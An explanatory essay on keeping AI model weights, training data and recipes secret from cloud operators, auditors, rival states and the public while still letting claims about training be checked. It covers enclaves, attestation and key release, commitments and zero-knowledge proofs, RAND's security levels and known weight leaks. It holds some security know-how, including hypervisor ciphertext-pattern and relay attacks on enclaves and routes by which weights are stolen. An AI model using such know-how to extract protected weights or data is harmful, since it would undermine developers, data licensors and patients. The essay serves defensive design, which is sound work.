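# Who must not see an AI model's weights and training data, and how enclaves and cryptographic proofs keep them hidden

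## Training claims and the two tools that check them in secret

A training claim is a statement about how somebody made an AI model, such as which data they used, how much computing they spent, or which procedure they followed. Regulators, customers and other governments may want to check the claim, but the developer often wants to keep the evidence secret, above all the finished model and the text it learned from. Two tools let an outsider check a claim without obtaining the model or the text. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor, built so that the machine's owner cannot read what runs inside. A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It usually works together with a commitment, a short string that fixes a secret value without revealing it. Both tools leave some information visible to some people, and they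 differ in whom they keep out.

### Weights, architecture, data, checkpoints

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned. *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank paper on openly released models from the Centre for Future Generations, calls them "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behavior". Training begins with some starting values for these numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the next bit of text well. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including the number of layers, the width of each layer and the order of the multiplications. It takes so little room that *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, covers it in a short table. For the model with 7 billion weights, the table lists 32 layers and a "hidden size" of 4,096, which is the length of the list of numbers passed from one layer to the next.

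Anyone who has both a model's weights and its architecture can run it. Developers often publish the architecture, so in practice the weights are the secret worth stealing. A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so 13 billion of them take 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, a manual page for a library that many developers use to train large models, gives about 22 gigabytes for 11 billion weights, based on the same calculation.

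A language model's training data is mostly text, which developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining, the long first stage, processed 5.93 trillion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model. Fine-tuning is a much shorter, later stage in which a developer continues training a general model on a smaller, specialised dataset.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. To resume from one, the developer also needs the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. With Adam, a very common algorithm, these take 8 bytes per weight, according to DeepSpeed. A model of 13 billion weights, saved at 32 bits with its optimizer state, therefore needs 52 + 104 = 156 gigabytes. Long runs produce many checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026)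 used ten selected from a single run, the earliest after 1 billion tokens and the last after about 4 trillion. Checkpoints are the closest thing to a record of how a model was trained, which is why many ways of checking a training claim rely on them. Each one, at least from the later part of a run, is also a more or less working copy of the model.

### Medical text in a rented data centre

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general model with 13 billion weights on licensed medical text, using machines rented from a cloud company. Afterwards, it must show an auditor that it used that text and nothing else. It cannot give the auditor copies of the text and weights, because the licence forbids sharing the text, some of the text may describe patients, and the weights are what the developer sells.

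Something close to this model exists. In *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) took Meta's LLaMA2 models, one of them with 13 billion weights, and trained them further on 129 billion tokens. The mix was 15 parts biomedical literature, 1 part clinical notes and 4 parts general text, which they added so that the models would not lose what they already knew. Because one token in five was not medical, "medical text only" would have been a false claim about Me-LLaMA. Xie and colleagues also faced the secrecy problem. When they compared their models with ChatGPT and GPT-4, they left out the datasets with patient information, because privacy concerns ruled out sending those to an outside company. Their pretraining ran on a supercomputer at the University of Florida, where several of them work, so it did not involve a cloud company, as the training in the example does.

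A training claim involves three parties. The prover (the developer) makes the claim, the verifier (the auditor) checks it, and the operator (the cloud company) runs the machines and can physically reach them. One party can fill two of these roles. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cloud provider that fine-tunes its own secret model on a customer's data. The provider is both prover and operator. The customer is the verifier, and since it supplied the data, only the weights need to be hidden from it.

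A developer's claim to have trained a model only on the declared data is hard to verify. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so a checkpoint carries traces of recent data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) object that, with methods of this kind, traces of the declared data do not rule out additional, undeclared data. That seems right. To show that no other data was used, the developer has to account for every step from the starting weights to the final ones. Verifying this stricter claim therefore involves more secret material: all the training text, the order in which it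 was used, and the checkpoints saved along the way.

The obvious way to check a training claim is to repeat part of the training and compare the results. The scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) does this, but it requires the developer to share the training data with the verifier. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, has the same problem with weights. Encrypting the checkpoints does little to hide them, because the verifier has to decrypt them to repeat the computation, so the proposal relies on in-house checks or on third parties whom the law would bind to secrecy. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the verifier holds only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. The rerun happens on a neutral cluster, a set of machines that both sides trust, which outputs a pass without revealing the inputs.

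A neutral cluster works well if one is available. An enclave is an attempt to create a similarly trusted place inside someone else's machine. A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted place, because the developer does the heavy computing and sends the verifier a proof it can check alone.

### What goes in and what comes out

An enclave takes in a program and encrypted data and, if it works as designed, releases only what the program was written to output. The industry calls this confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines as the protection of "data in use". Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, whereas an enclave also keeps the data encrypted in memory during the computation. In the example, the weights and the medical text travel to the data centre encrypted, the enclave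 decrypts them out of the operator's reach, and the new weights leave encrypted. Attoresi writes in *Confidential computing*, an explainer from the European Union's data-protection supervisor, that this removes the need to trust the operator and makes the hardware manufacturer the root of trust. But Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that some trust in the operator remains, because it still has to protect the chips from physical attack.

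Training need not happen entirely inside an enclave. In Jin and colleagues' method, training runs on ordinary chips while the provider records hashes. An enclave later recomputes small blocks of the run that the customer selects and returns only the verdict. This suits their case because the operator owns the weights anyway, but the medical developer's weights would be exposed in the cloud company's ordinary memory throughout the run.

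Attestation lets someone far away check what runs inside an enclave. The hardware hashes the loaded code and settings, then uses a key in the chip to sign a report containing this hash, known as the measurement. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one they expected. Key release builds on this check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a manufacturer who wants to run a model on a customer's device without letting the customer see it. The manufacturer's server sends the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after the device has passed the check. Attestation identifies the code, but somebody still has to read it and decide whether it does what the developer says.

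A commitment turns a value of any size into a short string. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives two key properties. A commitment is hiding if the string reveals nothing about the value, and binding if nobody can later pass off a different value as the original. The medical developer could commit to the licensed text before training and to the finished weights afterwards, and give both strings to the auditor. The strings might total a few dozen bytes and would bind the developer to many gigabytes of data that the auditor has never seen.

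A zero-knowledge proof has a public input, called the statement, and a secret input, called the witness, which contains the values that make the statement true. The prover uses both to compute a proof. The verifier then runs a program that checks the proof against the statement and accepts or rejects it. Balan and colleagues list three requirements. An honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement (completeness), no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement (soundness), and the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge).

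A proof of training shows, roughly, that the weights behind one commitment came from running a stated procedure on the data behind another. The weights and the data are the witness. *ZKBoost* (2026) contains such a proof for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees and needs far less computing than a language model. Proving the same for language models is impractical with current techniques, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network many times smaller than a model of 13 billion weights. A fine-tuning run can have thousands of steps.

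Liang and colleagues prove how well a model scores on a test, which takes less computation than proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some test text, and the developer proves the committed model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds for the parts of the computation they measured, and checking it took under half a second. An auditor could learn this way that the model handles medical questions well, but not which text it was trained on.

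### Secrecy and soundness

Liang and colleagues' scheme needs soundness to protect the auditor from false claims, and zero knowledge to protect the developer's secrets. Soundness has to hold against a developer who will cheat in any way it can, for instance by swapping in other weights. Zero knowledge has to hold against an auditor who follows the procedure and reports honestly, but tries to work out the weights from everything it receives.

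A tool can reliably verify a training claim without keeping the model secret. Rerunning the training with the developer's own files is one example. Another is a SNARG, a short cryptographic proof that lets a verifier confirm a long computation without repeating it. Allen and colleagues point out that a plain SNARG doesn't guarantee that the witness, the private data used to make the proof, stays hidden, so a proof about a secret model may leak information about its weights. Hiding the witness requires an additional property called zero knowledge. The label "zk" doesn't reliably indicate that a product uses this property, since many blockchain products carry the label but process public transactions and leave the property unused.

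A tool can also keep data secret without verifying the claim about it. Suppose the medical developer commits to the licensed text, then trains on that text plus a few million scraped forum posts. The commitment is still binding and still hides the text from the auditor. But the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true, because nothing connects the committed text to the weights. An enclave without attestation leaves the auditor in the same position. The operator may see nothing, but the auditor must trust the developer about what ran.

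Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, observe that proofs of training do not show that the committed data came from an approved source. A developer could honestly prove that it trained on the committed data even if that data was never the licensed text, and the auditor could not tell because the data is hidden. In *ZKPROV*, the proof therefore ties the hidden dataset to a signature from an authority such as a hospital. In the example, the licensor could sign. To save computation, however, *ZKPROV* skips the proof of each training step and offers statistical assurance that the model could not have reached its state without the approved data. This is evidence that the developer trained on the licensed text, but it does not show that the developer used only that text.

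Secrecy and soundness are separate properties, but an enclave's secrecy depends on a kind of soundness. Allen and colleagues explain that a protected channel is worthless if the program at the far end passes on what it receives. If the operator can fake an attestation, the developer sends its decryption key to the wrong program, which exposes the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, a forgery by the developer deceives the auditor but exposes nobody's secrets. However, the computer that produces the proof needs the whole witness unencrypted. If the developer rents that computer, the cloud company can read the weights and the medical text, even though the auditor sees neither.

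## Who must not see the weights or the data

The medical developer deals directly with two outsiders, the cloud company and the auditor. Two others could also harm it. A foreign intelligence service might steal the model, and the public can read whatever the developer publishes or accidentally reveals. These four start with different access and would use what they obtained differently, so a tool that protects against the cloud company may be useless against the auditor.

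### What there is to hide

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes what a thief gains by taking a model's weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model. RAND estimates that running the stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also run it without the developer's monitoring or its restrictions on dangerous requests.

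Leaked training data often harms people other than the developer. Much of the text used to train large models is hardly secret, since developers scrape it from the web or buy it from commercial suppliers. But if licensed medical text leaks, the licensor loses sales, patients lose their privacy, and the developer may end up in court. The developer can't choose to release patients' medical histories the way it can choose to release its own weights.

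The architecture and the training recipe form a third kind of secret. The recipe includes the mix of data, the order of the training stages and the settings of the training algorithm. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, compares the theft of this know-how with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, whereas a thief with a stolen recipe must first train a model, which takes chips, data and engineers, but can then use the recipe to improve every model it trains. The paper cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

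Recipes are also harder to guard. A recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who devised it, and an enclave can't protect what an engineer remembers. RAND's 2024 report makes a similar point about architecture, which is small enough to memorise and which many employees need to know. A thief might also work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

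The last secret is how many chips the run uses, when it starts and how long it lasts. A competitor could use this to guess how capable the next model will be and when it will appear. This secret is the hardest of the four to keep. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4's training run, yet outsiders estimated it at thousands of processor-years, and RAND reprints the figure. Sometimes the verifier needs to know the size of the run, for example when a rule limits training compute.

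### The operator

Without safeguards, the operator can read everything that the developer's programs process. The developer can't keep everything encrypted because, as *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains, a processor needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights to run a model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for models of this size. An administrator at the cloud company who can read the machine's memory can therefore copy the weights and the medical text. The company might want to use them itself, particularly if it sells its own models, or an employee might want to sell them.

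Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out what each of three parties wants:

- The model owner wants to keep its weights and architecture from the other two, without having to trust them.
- The data owner wants the same for whatever it feeds into the model and gets back.
- The service provider, which is the operator here, wants to assure both of them that it cannot look.

An operator may want to be unable to see the weights or the data. It can then sell to customers who would otherwise keep their work on their own machines, and a hacker who breaks into its systems finds less to steal.

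The paper covers running a finished model but not training one. The requirements also apply to training, which adds others. The new weights are created on the operator's machines, and every checkpoint needs the same protection as the final model.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has set out requirements like these by role. Its *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls and what nobody should trust it with. The platform operator must not get unencrypted weights, the keys to them, or the decrypted contents of memory. The customer whose data goes into the model must not get the weights, the keys or "model internals". The model provider must not get access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs. The supplier of the enclave software should not hold the keys to the weights unless it also runs the key-release service.

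NVIDIA does not list size and timing among the things its design would hide from the operator, and it is hard to see how they could be hidden. The operator launches the machines, runs the network and storage, plans capacity, and bills the developer, so it knows how many machines the developer rented and for how long. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use, from what its design protects against. These are large exclusions because the operator has physical access to the machines.

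Patient records call for the strictest version of the requirement, that the cloud company be technically unable to read them. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* claims that regulation in fields such as healthcare and finance requires confidential computing "in many cases", but it names no such regulation, and NVIDIA sells the hardware. European data-protection law generally lets a hospital pass records to a cloud company under a contract with suitable safeguards, even if the company could technically read them. The stricter requirement is more likely to come from a hospital, or from a licensor that writes it into the licence.

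Some data owners want to keep the developer out too. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere began offering a version of its model service in which it says neither the cloud provider nor Cohere can read what customers send. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) connects the launch to a wider worry about what AI companies see and keep. That month, Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data-retention policy. Cohere's service covers only running a model, not training one. If a hospital demanded the same protection during training, the medical developer would have to train on text it could never read, which would make bad data much harder to notice.

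### The verifier

At first, an auditor has only what the developer sends and perhaps the same access to the model as any customer. But the most straightforward check, repeating part of the training, would give it both the training text and the checkpoints.

A dishonest auditor could run the model instead of paying for it, or sell it to a competitor. Even an honest auditor could expose the weights to theft. RAND lists 38 routes to stolen weights, including extra, less secure copies of sensitive data and outside vendors with access to information. An auditor holding the weights creates both risks. Even if a developer has spent millions on guarding its own servers, a thief would only need to get past the auditor's. Some of the security experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be safe unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens. Others found that unnecessary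 or unworkable, but such a limit would leave little room for an audit team.

The developer usually insists on keeping the weights from the verifier, and the licensor usually insists on the same for the medical text.

The verifier has to learn something, or it would have no claim to check. NVIDIA says that companies that do business with each other need not read all of each other's source code. They can agree on signed files, expected measurements, permitted network connections and rules for key release, although NVIDIA accepts that some high-stakes cases may still call for a source review or an outside audit. For the medical model, the auditor would probably have to know what the training program does and which licence covers the text, but would not have to read the text. The claim "we trained only on the licensed text" is about the recipe, so the developer has to reveal part of the recipe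 to make it.

### Rival states and other thieves

A rival state has no legitimate access unless it is the verifier under an agreement between governments. Otherwise it has to break in, bribe somebody, place its own candidate in a job or tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND grades defences on five security levels, according to the attacker they could probably stop. The budgets and staff numbers it gives for these attackers are rough upper limits for a single operation.

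| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
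| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations a year at the fourth level of attack, but only a handful at the fifth. A nation might use one of those few to steal a frontier model, but it would not use one on a 13-billion-weight medical model.

These levels rest on the judgement of experts, who disagreed more about the higher levels. A few thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while some thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the requirements into a standard for data centres.

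Enclaves first appear in RAND's scale at SL4. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires that the enclave resist physical attack, that the key encrypting the weights be created and kept inside it, and that the code be audited and signed in advance. The enclave is only part of the defence, because RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with perfect encryption can still lose its weights through a forgotten backup.

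At SL4 and above, the developer may want to hide the weights even from its own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model could do this from the start of pretraining. An employee who cannot read the weights cannot sell them or be blackmailed into handing them over. The owner would then have to either train the model entirely inside an enclave, or secure the training servers as well as it could and destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards.

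None of this does much to protect a company's know-how. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence gathering, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk at conferences, as the top threat. A company that judged its weights the likelier target might sensibly aim for SL4 on the weights and only SL2 on the know-how.

A rival state can also act through the operator. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services regularly use state power on their own soil. Such a government could order a cloud company to open its data centre.

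### What has leaked so far

RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks started with somebody who had received the weights legitimately, as an auditor would.

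The best-known cases since then involve other secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal account. eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* reports that the documents described Google's AI supercomputers and the software that coordinates them. Encrypting the weights would not have stopped him, because he copied documents by pasting the material into a note-taking app, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those.

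In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but no model weights, according to Fortune (2026). The company attributed the release to human error in packaging. In April a group of outsiders was reported to have been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights.

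A thief may not need to copy a model's weights to steal its abilities. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models by querying them on a huge scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading company's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record is still good evidence that weights leak through trusted recipients.

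### The public

The public sees what the developer publishes and whatever it can learn by querying the model. How much the public should see varies more than it does for any other observer.

Some developers publish their weights. Chinese companies especially have embraced these open-weight releases, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model is pointless once it is public. Most of these developers still keep their training text secret, for reasons that may include copyright, privacy and competition, though Olmo 3's makers released theirs. Claims about how an open-weight model was trained are easier to check because the auditor can have the final weights, but the training text usually stays secret, and the checkpoints may too.

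Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether their material may have been used. Under the Act's preamble, it should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, with allowance for trade secrets.

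The European Commission's July 2025 template for summarising training data asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most heavily. For commercially licensed material, they need only say that they have licences and what type of content these cover, such as text or images. A reader could learn that a developer had licensed some text, but not that the text was medical or who had sold it. Providers write the summaries themselves and attach no proof.

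The medical developer may not have to publish a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that threshold. If the developer did pass it, its summary would have to cover only the text it had added.

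### The requirements for the medical model

The grid below applies all this to the running example, assuming that the developer started from a model whose weights anybody can download, as Xie and colleagues did with LLaMA2. The architecture is therefore already public, and only the recipe is left to protect in that row. Several entries are matters of judgement. For example, the developer could reasonably decide to publish its recipe, but it isn't entitled to change the entries for the medical text.

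| | Cloud company (operator) | Auditor (verifier) | Rival state | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned weights** | Hide: it could copy the product | Hide: a second copy is easier to steal | Hide, though an unlikely target | Hide: the developer sells access |
| **Medical text** | Hide: licence and patient privacy | Hide the text, show that it is the licensed text | Hide: patients' details | Hide, with at most a general description |
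| **Training recipe** | Hide where possible | Show the parts the claim is about | Hide where possible | The developer's choice |
| **Size and timing of the run** | Cannot hide: it rents out the machines | May see | Little harm | Little harm |

A company training a frontier model from scratch would fill in the grid differently. It would keep its architecture secret from the public and rival states, and it would have to plan for the attackers in the bottom two rows of RAND's scale. It might also want to hide when the run started and how many chips it used, although its cloud provider would know both.

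## How an enclave hides weights and data from the operator

The medical text and the fine-tuned weights have to pass through the cloud company's machines without the company reading them. The enclave consists of a confidential virtual machine and the GPUs attached to it, which are the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic in training. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on part of a real server. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory so that the server's owner can't read it.

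Suppose the training job has run for a day, stopped, and now has to resume. The company's disks hold three files that the developer encrypted: the last checkpoint (156 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state), the licensed text, and the training script with its settings. The keys to all three are on a server in the developer's office.

### Encrypting the virtual machine's memory

The hypervisor, the cloud company's software for creating and running virtual machines, first loads an image containing an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and a small loader program. The company can read this image because its own software loads it, so the developer keeps the recipe out of it. The processor hashes the image as it loads, which produces the measurement.

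In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain how AMD's server chips protect the machine from then on. A small security processor on the chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controller, the circuit that connects the processor to the memory modules. The hypervisor cannot reach the key. Data stays readable inside the chip, but the controller encrypts it on the way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so an administrator who dumps the server's memory gets ciphertext.

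The controller uses AES, the standard cipher, which works on 16 bytes at a time. AMD's newer server chips can run it in a mode called XTS with 256-bit keys, and older ones use 128-bit keys and a close relative called XEX. In both, the ciphertext C of a block P is

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES under the virtual machine's key, ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, and T is a mask that the hardware computes from the block's physical address. The same line of a patient's record therefore looks different in two different places. An attacker who copies an encrypted block to another address gets nonsense when the controller decrypts it.

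The encryption formula does not change over time, however, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. A hypervisor watching that address can tell when its contents change and when they change back. Researchers have built attacks that use these patterns. AMD's current chips offer a countermeasure, ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the ciphertext, and a customer can require it for the machine to start.

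Intel's equivalent, TDX, takes the same approach. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, each virtual machine gets its own temporary key, which an AES engine in the memory controller uses to encrypt that machine's memory. Intel also uses XTS mode.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor still decides which physical memory each of the virtual machine's addresses refers to. It could swap encrypted pages without decrypting them, so that a program sending out a public file sends a page of patient records instead. AMD's chips therefore keep a table recording which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page and the address where the page belongs. The processor checks this table whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory, and a mismatch causes a fault.

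### Attestation and key release

The virtual machine contains no secrets yet. To get the keys, the loader sends the developer's server a report from the processor and one from each GPU. The processor's report contains the measurement of the image. Each GPU signs its own report, and the signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, as described in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

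Gu and colleagues traced how the GPU check works on NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100. Software inside the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The check therefore relies on NVIDIA to make the chip, sign its firmware, run the revocation service and supply the reference values.

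The conditions that the server checks before it sends a key are its key-release policy. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open format for such policies called the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements of the software that may decrypt them, along with the hardware evidence it requires. The model's builder signs it, and so does the custodian, who runs the server that releases keys. The exchange works as follows:

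1. The virtual machine asks for the key, and the server replies with a random challenge that it will accept only once.
2. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. It then obtains an attestation that covers the challenge, the measurement and the public key.
3. The server checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates, and compares the measurement with the approved list.
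4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

The challenge stops the cloud company from reusing an old attestation. The fresh key pair guards against a relay, in which the company starts an approved virtual machine and passes off its attestation as another program's. The other program could not decrypt the reply, because the private key never leaves the approved machine.

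When Siddique ran the public example, the server released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for an altered one. This shows that the logic works, but Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that the example runs as one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The format's 91 public tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the real exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies.

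Some limits would remain even if every test used real hardware. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge attestations that the server can't tell from real ones, because their signatures are valid. Approved software can also leak the weights, and Siddique gives the example of an application that passes attestation but has an export function. The format requires the virtual machine to renew its authorisation regularly and to wipe its key if the authorisation lapses, but he concedes that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has been erased from memory.

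OPAQUE designed the manifest for running finished models on a customer's machines, but the same exchange would suit the medical developer's training job, with the checkpoint and the text in place of the finished weights. The job's policy should also require confidential mode on every GPU and rule out NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps the encryption but turns the chip's performance counters back on. Those counters could help an observer infer what the chip is doing. The developer has to keep the key server off the cloud company's machines or put it in its own enclave, because a company that controls the server can take the keys.

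### Moving a batch to the GPU

Once the loader has the keys, it decrypts the script, the text and the checkpoint inside the encrypted memory. The script then picks a batch of text, perhaps 32 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about half a megabyte at four bytes per token.

The batch has to cross PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's white paper on the design, notes that devices for recording PCIe traffic are common in the industry. The GPU also can't fetch the batch from the virtual machine's private memory, because the processor blocks attached devices from reading that memory.

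NVIDIA's solution starts when the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives them a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out from their messages. They derive the session keys from this secret, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and for each direction of data transfer. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100.

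The driver encrypts the batch with one of these keys and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, NVIDIA's name for a staging area in unprotected memory that the cloud company can read. The GPU's copy engine, a circuit for moving data, fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, checks it and decrypts it into the GPU's memory. Results come back the same way in reverse.

These transfers use AES in GCM mode with a 256-bit key. GCM mixes a counter into every message, so two identical batches look unrelated, and attaches a tag that shows whether anyone has altered the data. If the company records a message and sends it again, the check fails because the counter has changed. The memory encryption described earlier has no such counter, since storing one for every small block would take extra space and time.

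An administrator can ordinarily read a GPU's memory directly, which would make encrypting the traffic pointless. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host from accessing it. The firewall also hides nearly all of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells through which outside software manages the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all of the register addresses on an H100, about 4.2 million, from the host. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 per cent (1,042 addresses) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what most of those registers do, and Gu and colleagues want it to.

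The GPU also controls what can leave the protected region. Once one of its computing units has accessed protected memory, any attempt by that unit to access memory outside the region causes a fault. The copy engine can move data out, but encrypts it first.

Gu and colleagues found that the host can still see some message headers and timing patterns, so the company can learn something about the job's activity. NVIDIA plans to replace the staging buffer on suitable hardware with a standard called TDISP, under which the GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory directly and the link itself would encrypt the traffic. The driver that Gu and colleagues examined did not support this on Hopper or its successor, Blackwell, and Linux first added partial support in February 2026.

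### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

The weights now sit unencrypted in the H100's memory. The GPU's memory chips share a package with the processor, and NVIDIA judged them safe from the usual tools for tapping a connection. The firewall and the rules about the protected region keep the operator away from the weights. Spheron, a cloud vendor, claims on its blog that the H100 and later GPUs encrypt everything they write to memory, but this contradicts the engineers who designed the H100.

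It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper covers both generations and describes encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU and, for Blackwell, between GPUs. It never plainly lists the GPU's memory as encrypted. One sentence mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this could just be a loose way of describing data in transit. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also write that data in GPU memory is encrypted, but they studied speed and took the security for granted.

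By contrast, Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, state that the memory stays unencrypted on both generations. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say the same in *CloakLM*. They think encrypting the weights would slow the GPU prohibitively because it reads them constantly. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a B300, a Blackwell GPU, multiplies matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed in confidential mode, which is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it.

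Blackwell's memory is very probably plaintext too, and developers should assume it is. The cloud company's administrators still can't read it through software. A thief with physical access would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues think would very likely destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the memory so that a stolen copy is hard to reassemble. They describe this as a way to make theft harder, and they designed it for running models, leaving training for later work.

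### Links between GPUs

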